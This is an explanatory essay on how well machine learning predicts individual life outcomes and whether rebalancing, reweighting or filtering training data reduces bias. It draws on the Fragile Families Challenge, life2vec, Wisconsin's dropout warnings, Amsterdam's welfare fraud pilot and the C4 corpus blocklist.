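The organisers also fitted a simple regression with four variables: the mother's race, education and marital status when the child was born, and the outcome, or a similar measure, when the child was nine. The best submissions did only slightly better than this regression, and many did worse.

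Teams used a wide range of methods but made similar predictions. For every outcome, even the two most different submissions were closer to each other than the best one was to the truth. Combining submissions barely improved accuracy. The methods may have reached the limit of the data, which would make nearly all the remaining error irreducible, but these results do not prove that.

That doesn't follow, because all the teams learned from the same families and would share any error that comes from having too few examples. For grades, they had 2,121 examples. If each of the 12,942 variables had only two possible values, there would be 2^12,942 possible records, far more than the number of people who have ever lived. Lundberg and colleagues point out that even an expert who cut the list to 1,000 variables, and let them interact only in pairs, would still have 500,500 numbers to estimate. The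 Challenge measured only the sum of the two errors, so we can't tell from it how large each one was.

Nobody could predict much from the data, even though more than 750 published articles had used them. One possible explanation is that most social research compares averages between groups, and researchers can estimate an average well even if individuals vary widely around it. Centaur has the opposite problem, since it predicts well without explaining much. Salganik and colleagues also consider the possibility that researchers understand child development rather poorly.

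### What the surveys missed

To find out why the predictions failed, Lundberg and colleagues interviewed 73 people in 40 of the families. They deliberately included many children whose grades were much higher or lower than the best model had predicted. The main interviewers didn't know the child's grades or the prediction, which made them less likely to steer the conversation towards an explanation.

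Some predictions failed because of events after the children were nine. One girl, whom the researchers call Bella, had a stable childhood until her father died unexpectedly and her mother became depressed. She began to struggle at school and eventually dropped out. A boy called Charles had a much smaller disruption. In the term the study covered, he did his online schoolwork in the basement, where he often played video games. His grade average was 1.75, against a prediction of 3.15. His grades recovered after his mother made him work upstairs again.

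Other failed predictions involved things the study could have recorded but didn't. When Lola was young, an elderly neighbour got her ready for school every morning, and her grandparents provided an address that got her into a better school. Her grade average was 3.75, well above the predicted 3.04. The study also recorded some things too coarsely. At nine, Hennessey said she was "not very close" to her mother, which was the most distant answer available. In the interview, she described physical fights and her mother calling the police. Her grade average was 1.25, while the model had predicted 2.71.

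The interviews did not turn up a short list of questions that, if added to the survey, would have helped with many children. A neighbour mattered for one child, and a landlord who built a home gym mattered for another. A survey that covered all such influences would need even more variables, which would make the learning error harder to control.

The interviews can't show how much of the error each cause accounts for. People can usually find a reason for how their lives turned out, and other children may have lost a parent without their grades falling. Charles's case is still convincing, because no survey of nine-year-olds could have recorded where he would sit several years later.

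### Predicting deaths in Denmark

Surveys are expensive, so they rarely follow more than a few thousand people, while government registers cover whole countries. Savcisens, Eliassi-Rad and colleagues trained a model called life2vec on Danish registers and contrasted its results with those of the Fragile Families Challenge (*Using Sequences of Life-events to Predict Human Lives*, 2023).

life2vec treats a life as a text. Each job record or hospital visit becomes a short "sentence" of codes for details such as occupation, income level or diagnosis, along with the date and the person's age. The researchers first trained the model to fill in missing codes and recognise whether events were in the right order. They then trained it to predict, from records for 2008 to 2015, who would die in the following four years, and tested it on people aged roughly 35 to 65.

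News reports widely quoted the model's accuracy of 78.8%. The Social Complexity Lab (2023), which built the model, explains that this figure is for a balanced test, equivalent to 50,000 people who died and 50,000 who survived. In reality, more than 95% of people in this age range survived, so predicting survival for everyone would be more than 95% accurate.

A balanced accuracy of 79% could mean that a model correctly identifies 70% of the people who die and 88% of those who survive, a split that roughly fits life2vec's other published scores. Among 10,000 people of whom 400 die, such a model would predict 1,432 deaths, but only 280 of those people would die, so about four out of five of its predictions of death would be wrong. Still, the people it picked would have a 20% risk of dying, compared with 1.4% for everyone else. The model would be quite good at identifying people at higher risk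 but poor at predicting whether a particular person will die. In Scientific American's *Can this AI Tool Predict Your Death?*, a risk researcher says that actuaries give people risk scores instead of classifying them as dead or alive.

The gap between life2vec and the Challenge models is also smaller than it looks. Life2vec's main score was 0.41, a corrected version of the correlation between its yes-or-no predictions and what happened. Squaring this gives about 0.17, close to the best R² for grades in the Challenge but well above the 0.05 for eviction. The comparison is rough because the measures, outcomes and populations all differ.

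The supplement to the published version, *Using sequences of life-events to predict human lives*, shows how much the model and the data each contributed:

| Model and data | Accuracy on the balanced test |
|---|---|
| life2vec, job and health records | 78.8% |
| life2vec, job records only | 76.4% |
| Older type of sequence model (a recurrent network) | 77.8% |
| Logistic regression | 63.9% |
| Life tables | 55.5% |

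The simplest models were far behind, unlike in the Challenge. But the new design added only one percentage point over the older network, less than the health records added. Some of the deaths to which life2vec gave the lowest probability came from accidents, a heart attack and a brain tumour. It also performed worse for deaths later in the four years, as one would expect if events after the cut-off matter.

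### Predicting births in the Netherlands

PreFer, a challenge to predict who in the Netherlands would have a child, tests the two kinds of "more data" more directly. *Combining the Strengths of Dutch Survey and Register Data* (2024) describes its two datasets. The registers contain detailed histories of millions of people but nothing about their attitudes, which a much smaller survey asked about.

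*Births are difficult to predict even with rich survey and full-population register* (2026) reports that births were hard to predict from either the survey or the register data. Because the registers cover millions of people, the difficulty there probably comes from missing information rather than a shortage of examples.

The registers don't record what people want. The survey included questions about attitudes, but people change their minds, some pregnancies are unplanned, and some couples who want a child can't conceive.

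Researchers have also turned such records into plain text that language models can read. *The Book of Life approach* (2025) describes software that, for PreFer, turned register records into more than 100 million texts of about three pages each. *Using Text-Based Life Trajectories from Swedish Register Data to Predict Residential Mobility* (2025) uses a similar method to predict who will move house, and finds that text avoids the problems caused by changes in how officials coded the records over time. Text lets a model use more of the available information, but it doesn't add information that was never recorded.

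*LifeSentence* (2026) trains a language model on data from long-running surveys and has it write out whole life histories. These histories reproduced the higher pay of educated people, the gender wage gap and the drop in women's earnings after they have children, although nobody had specified these patterns in the model. This is good evidence that the model learned how groups differ, but it doesn't show that the model can predict which particular woman's pay will fall.

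Richer kinds of information may improve predictions. *Large language models predict cognition and education* found that essays by people born in Britain in 1958 predicted their cognitive ability and education about as well as genetic data or expert assessments did, or better. An essay can include details that questionnaires leave out. But people born in 1958 went through a very different education system, so the result may not hold for pupils today.

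### Should predictions decide who gets help?

In *Against Predictive Optimization*, Wang, Kapoor and colleagues (2023) argue that organisations should generally not decide how to treat individuals based on machine learning predictions of their futures. They call systems that do this "predictive optimization". One example is COMPAS, which predicts whether a defendant will reoffend.

Developers sell these systems as accurate, fair and efficient. Wang and colleagues reviewed 387 reports, articles and other sources, and argue that the systems fail by their developers' own standards. They identify recurring flaws that better technology can't easily fix, including the limited predictability of people's lives, labels that don't measure what matters, and accurate predictions that don't lead to good decisions. They conclude that a system should be presumed illegitimate unless its developer can show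 how it avoids these flaws.

Even perfect risk predictions wouldn't be enough to decide whom to help, because they show who is likely to do badly, not who would benefit from help. Suppose tutoring cuts the risk of dropping out from 40% to 38% for one group of students and from 20% to 12% for another. A school that tutors 100 students from the higher-risk group would prevent two dropouts, but it could prevent eight by tutoring 100 students from the other group instead.

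The usual argument for using weak predictions is that someone has to decide who gets help, and even a weak prediction may be better than the current method. Simulations of bail decisions in New York suggest that this can be true. A model with a low R² can also be useful when the outcome is rare. *The InterModel Vigorish (IMV) as a flexible and portable approach* reports that about 6% of families in the Challenge's training data were evicted. Suppose a model could identify a tenth of families with a 20% risk of eviction, while the rest had a risk of about 4.4%. Its R² would be about 0.04, but a charity that helped only the high-risk families would reach a third of those who would be evicted.

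I find both arguments sound as far as they go, and which of them matters more depends on the decision.

The reply is stronger when a mistake leads to unneeded tutoring than when it leads to jail time. Its strength also depends on what the model replaces. Salganik and colleagues recommend checking whether a complex model predicts better than a simple one or an expert before using it on people.

### Wisconsin's dropout warnings

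From 2012 to 2023, Wisconsin's education department gave schools a score for each middle-school student's chance of graduating on time. Perdomo, Britton and colleagues (2023) examined almost a decade of its data in *Difficult Lessons on Social Prediction from Wisconsin Public Schools* and found evidence for each side of the dispute.

The system predicted on-time graduation fairly well. About 97% of students it labelled low-risk graduated on time, compared with 83% of the moderate-risk group and under 70% of the high-risk group. Its AUC was 0.80, higher than for common pretrial tools. AUC measures only how well a model ranks people, so this contradicts the Fragile Families result less than it seems to. Based on the graduation rates and group sizes, the labels account for only about 12% of the variation in who graduated.

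It is less clear that the predictions helped anyone. The system labelled students high-risk if their score fell below a cut-off, so students just above and just below it were nearly identical apart from the label. Perdomo and colleagues compared these students and estimated that being labelled high-risk rather than moderate-risk raised the chance of graduating on time by about 5 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval ran from −2 to 12, so the label may have had no effect. But a true effect of 5 points would be large, about equal to the gap in graduation rates between a school at the 35th percentile and one at the 85th.

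An earlier randomised trial of warning systems in 73 Midwestern schools found slightly less chronic absence after a year, but no effect on suspensions or low grades. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* reports that the state of Wisconsin didn't tell schools how to act on the scores or systematically record what help they gave. So if the labels had no effect, nobody can tell whether the help didn't work or students never received it.

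Perdomo and colleagues then asked whether schools needed individual scores. They trained one model on all the data and another only on facts about schools and districts, such as class sizes and local incomes. Each model picked the 11% of students it considered most at risk. Of the students the full model picked, 61% graduated on time, compared with 68% of those the school-level model picked.

Per 1,000 students, the full model therefore found 390 who wouldn't graduate on time, and the other model found 320. Perdomo and colleagues argue that this difference doesn't matter. If help adds 5 percentage points to the chances of any student who isn't already almost certain to graduate, using either model leads to 50 more graduates per 1,000.

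The results depend heavily on that assumption. If help instead worked for one in eight of the students who would otherwise fail to graduate, the full model would lead to about 49 more graduates and the school-level model to 40. But the students picked by the school-level model had better attendance and test scores, so they may have been easier to help. Perdomo and colleagues found no sign that the effect differed between groups of students, but their estimates were so uncertain that they could easily have missed a difference.

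School-level targeting overlooks struggling students in good schools, but it suits kinds of help that can only go to a whole school, such as smaller classes. Perdomo told The Markup (2023) that this approach offers "a much more actionable way of improving graduation outcomes". The individual scores would also have put White students ahead of equally at-risk students who weren't White.

The Wisconsin results support Wang and colleagues' claim that accurate predictions may not lead to better decisions, but they don't support a general claim that such outcomes are unpredictable. They are also consistent with using prediction to direct help, because ranking schools by their expected graduation rates is a prediction too. Ranking schools works well in Wisconsin because the state's districts are so segregated by income, and Perdomo and colleagues warn against assuming the same of a place like New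 York City. Five of Wisconsin's more than 500 high schools account for a tenth of the students who leave without a diploma, and the state could identify those schools from their past graduation rates alone.

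## Does balancing a dataset make a system fairer?

Even when nobody can predict an outcome well, a developer can try to stop the errors from falling mostly on one group. The most common remedy is rebalancing, which means changing how often groups, or combinations of group and label, appear in the training data. Rebalancing can greatly reduce a gap in error rates between groups when the cause is too few examples. It helps much less when the cause is bad labels, missing information or cues that nobody thought to balance.

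### What rebalancing changes

Suppose a dataset contains 900 people from group A and 100 from group B. Ordinary training minimises

0.9 × (average loss for A) + 0.1 × (average loss for B)

A developer who wants the groups to count equally can change both weights to 0.5 in several ways:

| Method | Examples in training | Information about each group |
|---|---|---|
| Collect 800 more people from B | 900 from A, 900 from B | More about B |
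| Drop 800 people from A at random | 100 from A, 100 from B | Less about A |
| Use each person from B nine times | 900 from A, 900 from B (with copies) | Unchanged |
| Multiply the loss for each person from B by nine | 900 from A, 100 from B | Unchanged |

If a model can't learn both a rule that suits A and one that suits B, any of these methods may change which one it learns. Only collecting more data gives it new information, and this usually costs the most.

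Weighting examples sometimes has little effect. A model with enough parameters can fit every training example almost perfectly, so its loss is close to zero for both groups, and even multiplying one group's loss by nine adds very little. Alabdulmohsin, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *CLIP the Bias*, argue that this problem matters less for models that see billions of examples only a few times each, because such models never fit all of them. The team still dropped examples instead of weighting them, since earlier research had found that dropping tends to work better.

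Developers can also balance combinations of group and label to break a link between the two. In *Stop Preaching and Start Practising Data Frugality for Responsible Development of AI*, Wilson, Millard and colleagues (2026) tried this on pictures of handwritten digits in which 99% of the examples of each digit shared a colour. A model can do well on these by using colour and ignoring shape. The researchers compared random subsets of the data with subsets that included more of the oddly coloured digits or gave them more weight, and concluded that changing the mix can remove a known bias. This was an easy case because they knew what the shortcut was and which pictures contained it. They also warn that discarding too much data may amplify bias.

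### Will more examples help?

Chen, Johansson and Sontag (2018), in *Why Is My Classifier Discriminatory?*, recommend finding out why a group's error is high before trying to reduce it. They divide the error into noise, bias and variance. Noise is the irreducible error. Bias, in a narrower sense than usual, is the error from using a type of model that doesn't suit the group's pattern. Variance is the error from learning from one sample when another would have produced a somewhat different model.

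More examples of the same kind mainly reduce variance. To estimate how much they would help, a developer can train the model on larger and larger parts of the dataset and plot each group's error. The result is a learning curve, which usually comes close to

error with n examples = αn^(−β) + δ

Here α and β determine how high the curve starts and how fast it falls, and δ is the floor it approaches. In this made-up example, two groups have the same error now, with α = 2 and β = 0.5 for both:

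| | Group X | Group Y |
|---|---|---|
| Examples | 400 | 10,000 |
| Floor | 10% | 18% |
| Error now | 20% | 20% |
| Error with four times as many examples | 15% | 19% |

X's curve is still falling, so more examples would help. Y's curve is nearly flat, so the developer probably needs more information about each person. A flat curve can also mean that the model doesn't suit the group. Trying other types of model helps to distinguish these two causes. If one does better with the same data, missing information was not the whole problem.

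Chen and colleagues used census data on 32,561 people to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The model missed 44.8% of the women and 38.8% of the men above that threshold. This gap shrank by 40% as the training data grew from 1,000 to 10,000 people, and the fitted curves suggested that unlimited data would reduce it to about 4 percentage points. The false positive rate was about 8 points higher for men, and the curves suggested that more data would not narrow that gap.

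The researchers then examined which people accounted for the gap in missed high earners. Among managers and executives, the model missed 41.2% of high-earning women and 15.7% of high-earning men. The figures were much closer in other occupations. The researchers suggest that recording more specific types of managerial job might help.

A group's share of the data can be a poor guide to how accurate its predictions are. When Chen and colleagues predicted deaths in intensive care from doctors' and nurses' notes, the predictions were most accurate for Hispanic patients, who made up only 3% of the dataset, while White patients made up 71%. If more patients had been added from the smallest groups, some of the new data would have come from the group that already had the lowest error. In another test, which predicted book ratings from the text of reviews, the error was larger for books by women.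 Learning curves, which show how error changes with the amount of training data, suggested that more reviews of women's books might close the gap entirely.

The floor of a learning curve is hard to estimate from a small dataset, because the falling part of the curve dominates until there are many examples. Chen and colleagues also set aside biased labels, which a learning curve cannot reveal.

### The face classifiers, a year later

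The best-known improvement after a complaint about unbalanced data followed Gender Shades, a test of three companies' software for guessing gender from photographs. In August 2018, after all three companies had released new versions, Deborah Raji and Joy Buolamwini retested the products on the same faces. They published the results in 2019.

| Company | Gap between best- and worst-served groups, May 2017 | Same gap, August 2018 |
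|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 20.8 points | 1.5 points |
| Face++ | 33.7 points | 3.6 points |
| IBM | 34.4 points | 16.7 points |

Error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 17.7 to 30.4 percentage points, while those for lighter-skinned men, which were already close to zero, hardly changed. The overall error rate also fell for every company in the original test, so improving results for one group did not require worse results for another. Amazon and Kairos, which that test had not covered, had error rates of 31.4% and 22.5% for darker-skinned women.

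More varied training data probably helped shrink the gap. IBM and Microsoft both stressed the importance of data when they announced their new versions. But the companies did not publish their datasets or describe everything else they changed, so the re-test shows that they could shrink the gap within months, but not how they did it. The new versions may also have worked better on this set of faces than on others. The companies didn't have the photographs, but the original paper contained enough detail for them to reconstruct the set.

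A system's measured error rate can depend heavily on the method of testing. IBM reported an error rate of 3.5% for darker-skinned women on its own version of the test, counting only the answers in which its software was at least 99% confident. Raji and Buolamwini found an error rate of 17.0%.

### A controlled test of balancing

In an experiment, researchers can change a dataset's balance and keep everything else the same. In *Fairness Without Labels*, Dong, Manzano Rodríguez and colleagues (2025) began by testing a publicly available gender classifier on 2,504 faces, most of them East Asian. It classified 97.9% of the men correctly but only 48.6% of the women, so it mistook more than half of the women for men.

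They tried to improve the classifier using FairFace, a collection of photographs with similar numbers of people from seven racial groups, but did not use its gender labels. Instead, the classifier labelled the photographs itself, and they kept only the labels in which it was at least 90% confident. They then selected equal numbers of faces labelled male and female, retrained the classifier on those, and repeated the process. They call this pseudo-balancing because it balances the model's guesses instead of true labels.

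| Training | Accuracy for men | Accuracy for women | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 97.9% | 48.6% | 73.3% |
| Retrained on its own labels, not balanced | 97.4% | 54.1% | 75.7% |
| Retrained on its own labels, balanced | 82.4% | 77.3% | 79.8% |
| Retrained on FairFace's true labels | 95.4% | 79.7% | 87.5% |

Balancing made a large difference, since the classifier improved only a little when it retrained on its own labels without balancing. The gap in error rates between men and women fell from 49 percentage points to 5, partly because errors on men increased. Among 1,000 men and 1,000 women, the original classifier would misclassify about 21 men and 514 women, and the balanced one about 176 men and 227 women.

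The classifier that learned from true labels was more accurate for both groups than the balanced one, but had a gap of nearly 16 points between them. Anyone who compared only the gaps would therefore choose the balanced classifier, even though it was less accurate for both groups. Pseudo-balancing's main advantage is that it avoids the cost of labelling.

The results also depended heavily on the pool of photographs. With a pool of East Asian women, balancing reduced overall accuracy from 81.3% to 71.6%. This makes sense because every face in that pool that the classifier labelled male was a mistake, and balancing made those mistakes half of the training data. A smaller FairFace pool with exactly equal numbers of men and women left a gap of 35 points, which is harder to explain. Dong and colleagues tried many combinations of pool, method and confidence level, so the 5-point gap may be partly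 due to luck.

### Balanced labels, unbalanced pictures

Balancing a dataset can only even out things that somebody has labelled. Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2018), in *Balanced Datasets Are Not Enough*, tested how this limit affects models that recognise objects and activities in photographs of people. The COCO dataset had labels for objects such as plates, and the imSitu dataset had labels for activities such as cooking. They removed images until each label appeared about equally often with men and women.

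To measure bias amplification, they then trained a second model, which they called an attacker, to guess a person's gender from the first model's scores for objects or activities. They trained another attacker on the correct labels, after adding random mistakes until those labels were only as accurate as the first model. Amplification is the difference between the two attackers' success rates. If gender is easier to guess from the model's scores than from the altered labels, the model's output is more closely tied to gender than the labels and ordinary mistakes can explain.

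| Dataset | Gender guessed from the model's scores | Gender guessed from equally inaccurate labels | Amplification |
|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, original | 70.5% | 60.5% | 9.9 points |
| COCO, balanced | 63.2% | 52.9% | 10.4 points |
| imSitu, original | 76.9% | 56.5% | 20.5 points |
| imSitu, balanced | 74.8% | 53.2% | 21.6 points |

Guessing gender at random would be right 50% of the time. After balancing, the labels gave almost no information about gender, but the models' scores still gave some, and amplification was about the same as before.

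Wang and colleagues think unlabelled cues are responsible. Suppose a dataset has equal numbers of men and women cooking, but many of the cooking pictures also include unlabelled children. A model may learn to associate children with cooking. If children appear more often with women than with men across the whole dataset, the model will then predict "cooking" too often for women. COCO has labels for only 80 kinds of object, so most of what is in its pictures is unlabelled.

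The study is good evidence that balancing labels doesn't remove gender from a model's output, though it did reduce an attacker's success on COCO by 7 points. Part of the measured amplification may also come from the comparison, since the attacker used the model's detailed scores in one case and only yes-or-no labels in the other, and scores can carry more information. Balancing also cut COCO's training set from 22,826 images to 6,156 and made the model noticeably less accurate.

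Changing the training method worked better. Wang and colleagues trained the model alongside a second model that predicted gender from the first model's internal numbers, and rewarded the first model when those predictions were wrong. On the original COCO data, this reduced amplification to 4.6 points with little loss of accuracy. Combining it with balanced data reduced amplification to 2.5 points, but accuracy fell sharply because the balanced dataset had so few images.

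### Two kinds of bias in CLIP

One response to unlabelled cues is to label more of them. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues tried this when they trained more than 150 versions of CLIP, most on a billion image-text pairs.

They distinguish representation bias from association bias. A model has representation bias if it favours "man" over "woman" for pictures that give no evidence of either. It has association bias if it links an occupation more strongly with one gender. Their balancing method gives every example a weight q, chosen so that two averages over the dataset are close to zero:

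average of q(s − π) ≈ 0

average of q(s − π)y ≈ 0

For women, for instance, s is 1 if an example shows or mentions a woman and 0 if not, π is the share of women the developer wants, and y is 1 if the example involves a particular occupation. The first condition makes the overall share of women equal π, and the second makes the share among examples that involve the occupation equal π too. The researchers then used each example's weight as the probability of keeping it, which removed about 10% of the data.

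In some versions of the dataset, researchers also balanced related things, such as computers and briefcases, that a language model had suggested. A model might still link pilots with men if it has learned to link machines with men, since cockpits look like machines.

Balancing reduced both kinds of bias, but the details differed:

| | Representation bias | Association bias |
|---|---|---|
| Also balancing related things | Often helped further | Made the improvement smaller |
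| Switching to balanced data for the last 10% of training | Very effective | Much less effective |
| What mattered most | Which data came last | How long the model trained on balanced data |

The extra conditions probably hurt because no set of weights could satisfy all of them at once. So labelling more cues doesn't fully solve the problem Wang and colleagues found. The results also suggest that a developer who wants to weaken associations should balance the data from the start of training rather than add a short correction at the end.

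Balancing the data made models better at classifying images but worse at matching images with captions. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues traced this to the removal of examples showing people. Few images in standard classification tests show people, but more than 40% of those in one common matching test do. A developer who ran only the classification tests would therefore have missed the decline in matching.

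That damage disappeared with better data and a newer design. The researchers filtered out pairs whose text didn't fit the image and trained a related model, SigLIP, on 10 billion examples. Balancing then slightly improved quality on every test they report. It also reduced the largest association between gender and an occupation. To measure this, they showed the model pictures of a man and a woman and asked which person had the occupation. On one set of faces, the split for the most lopsided occupation narrowed from about 69/31 to about 65/35. Alabdulmohsin and colleagues still conclude that balancing is "insufficient" without other methods.

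### Amsterdam's welfare check

Amsterdam tried rebalancing in a system that, unlike these experiments, affected real people. Unusually, the city let outsiders examine the results. Journalists at Lighthouse Reports worked with MIT Technology Review and the newspaper Trouw on *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm*. The city gave them the code and ran tests for them on its confidential data.

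Amsterdam began designing the system, Smart Check, in 2019. That year, news emerged that the Dutch government had used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits. Officials had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents, most of them migrants or the children of migrants. Amsterdam wanted to investigate fewer welfare applicants while finding more of the applications with real problems. An investigation can involve bank statements, interviews and home visits. More than half of investigations found nothing wrong, according to a city official's figures in the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

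Smart Check used a method that lets people see how each input affects the score, rather than deep learning. Its 15 inputs included an applicant's assets and previous benefits, but not gender, nationality or age. Applicants who scored above 0.56 went to an investigator. According to the Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness*, the city's public description of the system, staff checked each flag and made the final decision.

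The training data had several common faults. It came from about 3,400 past investigations, so it contained only people staff had already chosen to investigate. More than half had the label "investigation-worthy", while caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people on benefits. The city admitted that its labels depended on subjective judgment.

It then had to choose a measure of fairness. Lighthouse Reports gives these figures for the first version of the model:

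| | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of the whole group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who had done nothing to justify it | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model disadvantaged non-Dutch applicants on the first three measures and Dutch applicants on the last. The figures imply that 47% of the Dutch applicants and 60% of the others were labelled "investigation-worthy". When those rates differ, making the groups equal on one measure generally makes them unequal on another. The city chose the measure based on the share of the whole group because it wanted to spread the burden of needless investigations evenly.

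In 2022 the city tested the model on recent applications, and experts reviewed them with no consequences for the applicants. The model was nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as people with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city also checked its caseworkers, which few organisations do, and found that they had the opposite bias, wrongly flagging more women and more Dutch people.

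The city responded by reweighting the training data. It gave less weight to non-Western applicants with the label "investigation-worthy" and more to those without it, and did the reverse for Western applicants. In a made-up example, 240 of 600 Western applicants (40%) and 240 of 400 non-Western applicants (60%) have the label. If each of the Western 240 counts as 1.2 people and each of the non-Western 240 as 0.8, and the other applicants' weights change to keep each group's total the same, the label applies to 48% of both groups. In the reweighted data, nationality no longer helps to predict the label. Reweighting doesn't change any individual label, so a caseworker's mistake stays in the data and only counts for more or less.

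On the test applications, the reweighting made Western and non-Western applicants about equally likely to be wrongly flagged. The city's own tests also suggested that the model was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. But the share of flags that were wrong now differed more between the two groups. The gap between full-time parents and other people also grew, although the city hadn't checked for that.

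A council of benefit recipients and advocates had already called on the city to stop the experiment, arguing that it was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. Hans de Zwart, an informal adviser to the city, warned that equal results for migrants overall could hide unfair results for migrant women, or for migrant women in particular districts.

In 2023 the city ran nearly 1,600 new applications through the model over about three months. The bias reappeared in the opposite direction. The model was now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others. It also led to more investigations and was no better than caseworkers at finding applications that deserved investigation.

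The model probably prompted extra investigations because it had learned from data in which most people deserved investigation, while few of the new applicants did. Lighthouse Reports notes that a higher cut-off would have fixed this. Nobody has explained the reversal. The new applicants may have differed from the earlier ones, or the reweighting may have fitted the earlier test too closely. The staff who reviewed the flags may also have cleared women and Dutch people more readily. That would make wrongful flags look more common in those groups whether a caseworker or the model had raised them, and the flags from both did show that pattern.

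The project's manager wanted another year of testing, but the city official in charge, Rutger Groot Wassink, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later said that an algorithm with so much bias would have been very hard to justify. The city had hoped to save €2.4 million a year. It estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 for a consultancy.

Stopping the pilot was reasonable, since the model had failed at both of its purposes. But the city went back to caseworkers who, by its own analysis, were also biased, and Pulitzer Center reports that the city had repeatedly delayed a promised study of that bias. The pilot shows that equal results on old cases are weak evidence of equal results on new ones. It is one case with a modest number of applications, so it doesn't prove that reweighting always fails on new people.

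### Better test data

Amsterdam learned of the reversal because it kept testing. Tests need good data too, and collecting photographs of people responsibly is slow. After Gender Shades, IBM built a dataset called Diversity in Faces from pictures on the photo-sharing site Flickr. The people who uploaded the pictures had allowed others to reuse them, but had never agreed to their use in face recognition research.

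Sony took more care with FHIBE, the Fair Human-Centric Image Benchmark, which its researchers described in *Nature* in November 2025. It contains 10,318 photographs of 1,981 people from 81 countries and territories. Sony paid the participants, obtained their consent and lets them withdraw their pictures. Participants reported details such as their age, pronouns and ancestry themselves, so researchers don't have to guess these from appearance. Annotators also marked features such as body position and the outline of hair and clothing.

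This detail can help developers explain an error as well as find it. Some models were less accurate for people who use "she/her" pronouns, and Sony's researchers linked this to the greater variety of hairstyles among those people. A developer who knows this can look specifically for photographs with more varied hairstyles, rather than just adding more women.

FHIBE is too small to supply enough of those photographs. It has about 24 people per country on average, and the main CLIP experiments used roughly 100,000 times as many images as FHIBE contains. Training on it would also spoil it as a test, because a model could do well on faces it had already seen without getting better at others. Developers can use a test set to find where a model fails, but they still have to find the data or training method that will fix it.

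### How many women should the data contain?

Balancing usually aims for equal shares, but a developer may want something else. Suppose the developer of an image generator wants the share of women in the pictures it produces of people in a given profession to match official American employment statistics. In *Don't Just "Fix it in Post"*, Biderman, Khan and colleagues (2026) ask what share of women the training images should then contain.

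A developer can't get a chosen share of a group in a generator's output just by using the same share in its training images, because the two can differ, as they did for Stable Diffusion's images of engineers. The developer can't simply correct for the difference either, because it varies with the occupation, the captions and the wording of the prompt, and later stages of training may change it. Biderman and colleagues say that no current training method reliably produces the chosen share.

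Companies have therefore tended to adjust the output instead. When DALL-E 2 produced mostly white men for prompts such as "CEO", OpenAI had the system add words such as "Black" or "female" to users' prompts without telling them. This made the pictures more varied without changing the model's associations.

Biderman and colleagues contrast this with average loss, which developers can forecast for a large model by training smaller ones first. The same approach might work here. Researchers could train several small generators on data with different shares of women, measure the share in each one's pictures, and check whether the relationship holds in a larger model. If it did, developers could calculate what share of women the training data needs to produce the share they want in the output. For now, they have to train a model, count the women in its pictures, change the data and retrain.

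## Does filtering or documenting a dataset reduce bias?

Filtering determines which pages and pictures enter a dataset, before any rebalancing. Almost all developers who train on web data filter it automatically, because a raw crawl contains too much spam, pornography, hate speech and privacy-notice text to remove by hand. Filtering can make a model's output less toxic, but it can also remove people who were already under-represented in the data, and there is little evidence that it weakens the associations behind biased predictions.

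### Word blocklists

The simplest filter is a list of forbidden words. Google researchers used the best-studied example to help make C4, a corpus drawn from the April 2019 scan of Common Crawl. Their software dropped lines with fewer than three words or no closing punctuation. It also dropped pages with fewer than five sentences and pages that a language detector rated less than 99% likely to be English. Finally, it removed every page, whatever its subject, that contained even one word from a list originally made to keep obscene phrases out of a search engine's suggestions.

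The list removed about 30 million pages, or 8% of those that passed the other steps. In *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021) sorted 100,000 of the removed pages into 50 groups by vocabulary. Only 16 groups, with 31% of the pages, were largely sexual. Others were about science, medicine, law or politics. Pages that mentioned a sexual orientation were especially likely to be removed. The researchers read a sample of removed pages that mentioned "lesbian" or "gay" and found that most were offensive or sexual, but 22% and 36% respectively were not. The list also removed discussions of same-sex marriage.

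The researchers used software trained on tweets to estimate each page's dialect. The list removed 42% of the pages labelled African American English and 32% of those labelled Hispanic-aligned English, but only 6.2% of those labelled White-aligned.

Those dialect labels are unreliable. In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) asked three native speakers of African American English to read 1,054 pages that the same software picked out of C4. The speakers found features of the dialect in 45% of the pages to which the software gave a probability of 50% to 60%, but in only 23% of those above 90%. Many of the rest were lists of search terms and rappers' names. The 42% therefore mixes real writing with junk, and the loss of real writing could be larger or smaller. Some real writing was lost, because every grammatical feature of the dialect that Deas and colleagues measured became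 rarer after the blocklist was applied.

### Quality classifiers

A second kind of filter compares each page with writing that the developer considers good. Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt the one that OpenAI used for GPT-3. They took equal amounts of text from Wikipedia, a collection of books, and web pages popular on the discussion site Reddit, and labelled all of it "high quality". They labelled a random sample of Common Crawl "low quality". They then fitted a logistic regression to tell the two apart:

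score = 1 / (1 + e^−(b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …))

Each x records how often a word or short phrase appears, and each w is a fitted weight. The score is the estimated probability that a page belongs with the high-quality text.

The researchers ran the classifier on 910,000 articles from the newspapers of 1,410 American high schools to see whose writing scores well. Scores were higher for larger schools and for schools in urban, wealthier and better-educated areas. Each effect was modest. Scores were about 7 percentage points higher in an entirely urban county than in an entirely rural one. A doubling of local house prices added 1 point, as did a 17-point rise in the share of adults with a degree. All the school and area characteristics together accounted for only 14% of the variation between schools.

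Small differences in score can still matter, because of how OpenAI used the scores. Its 2020 paper on GPT-3 describes a random rule, under which the chance of keeping a page works out as

chance of keeping a page = 1 / (2 − score)⁹

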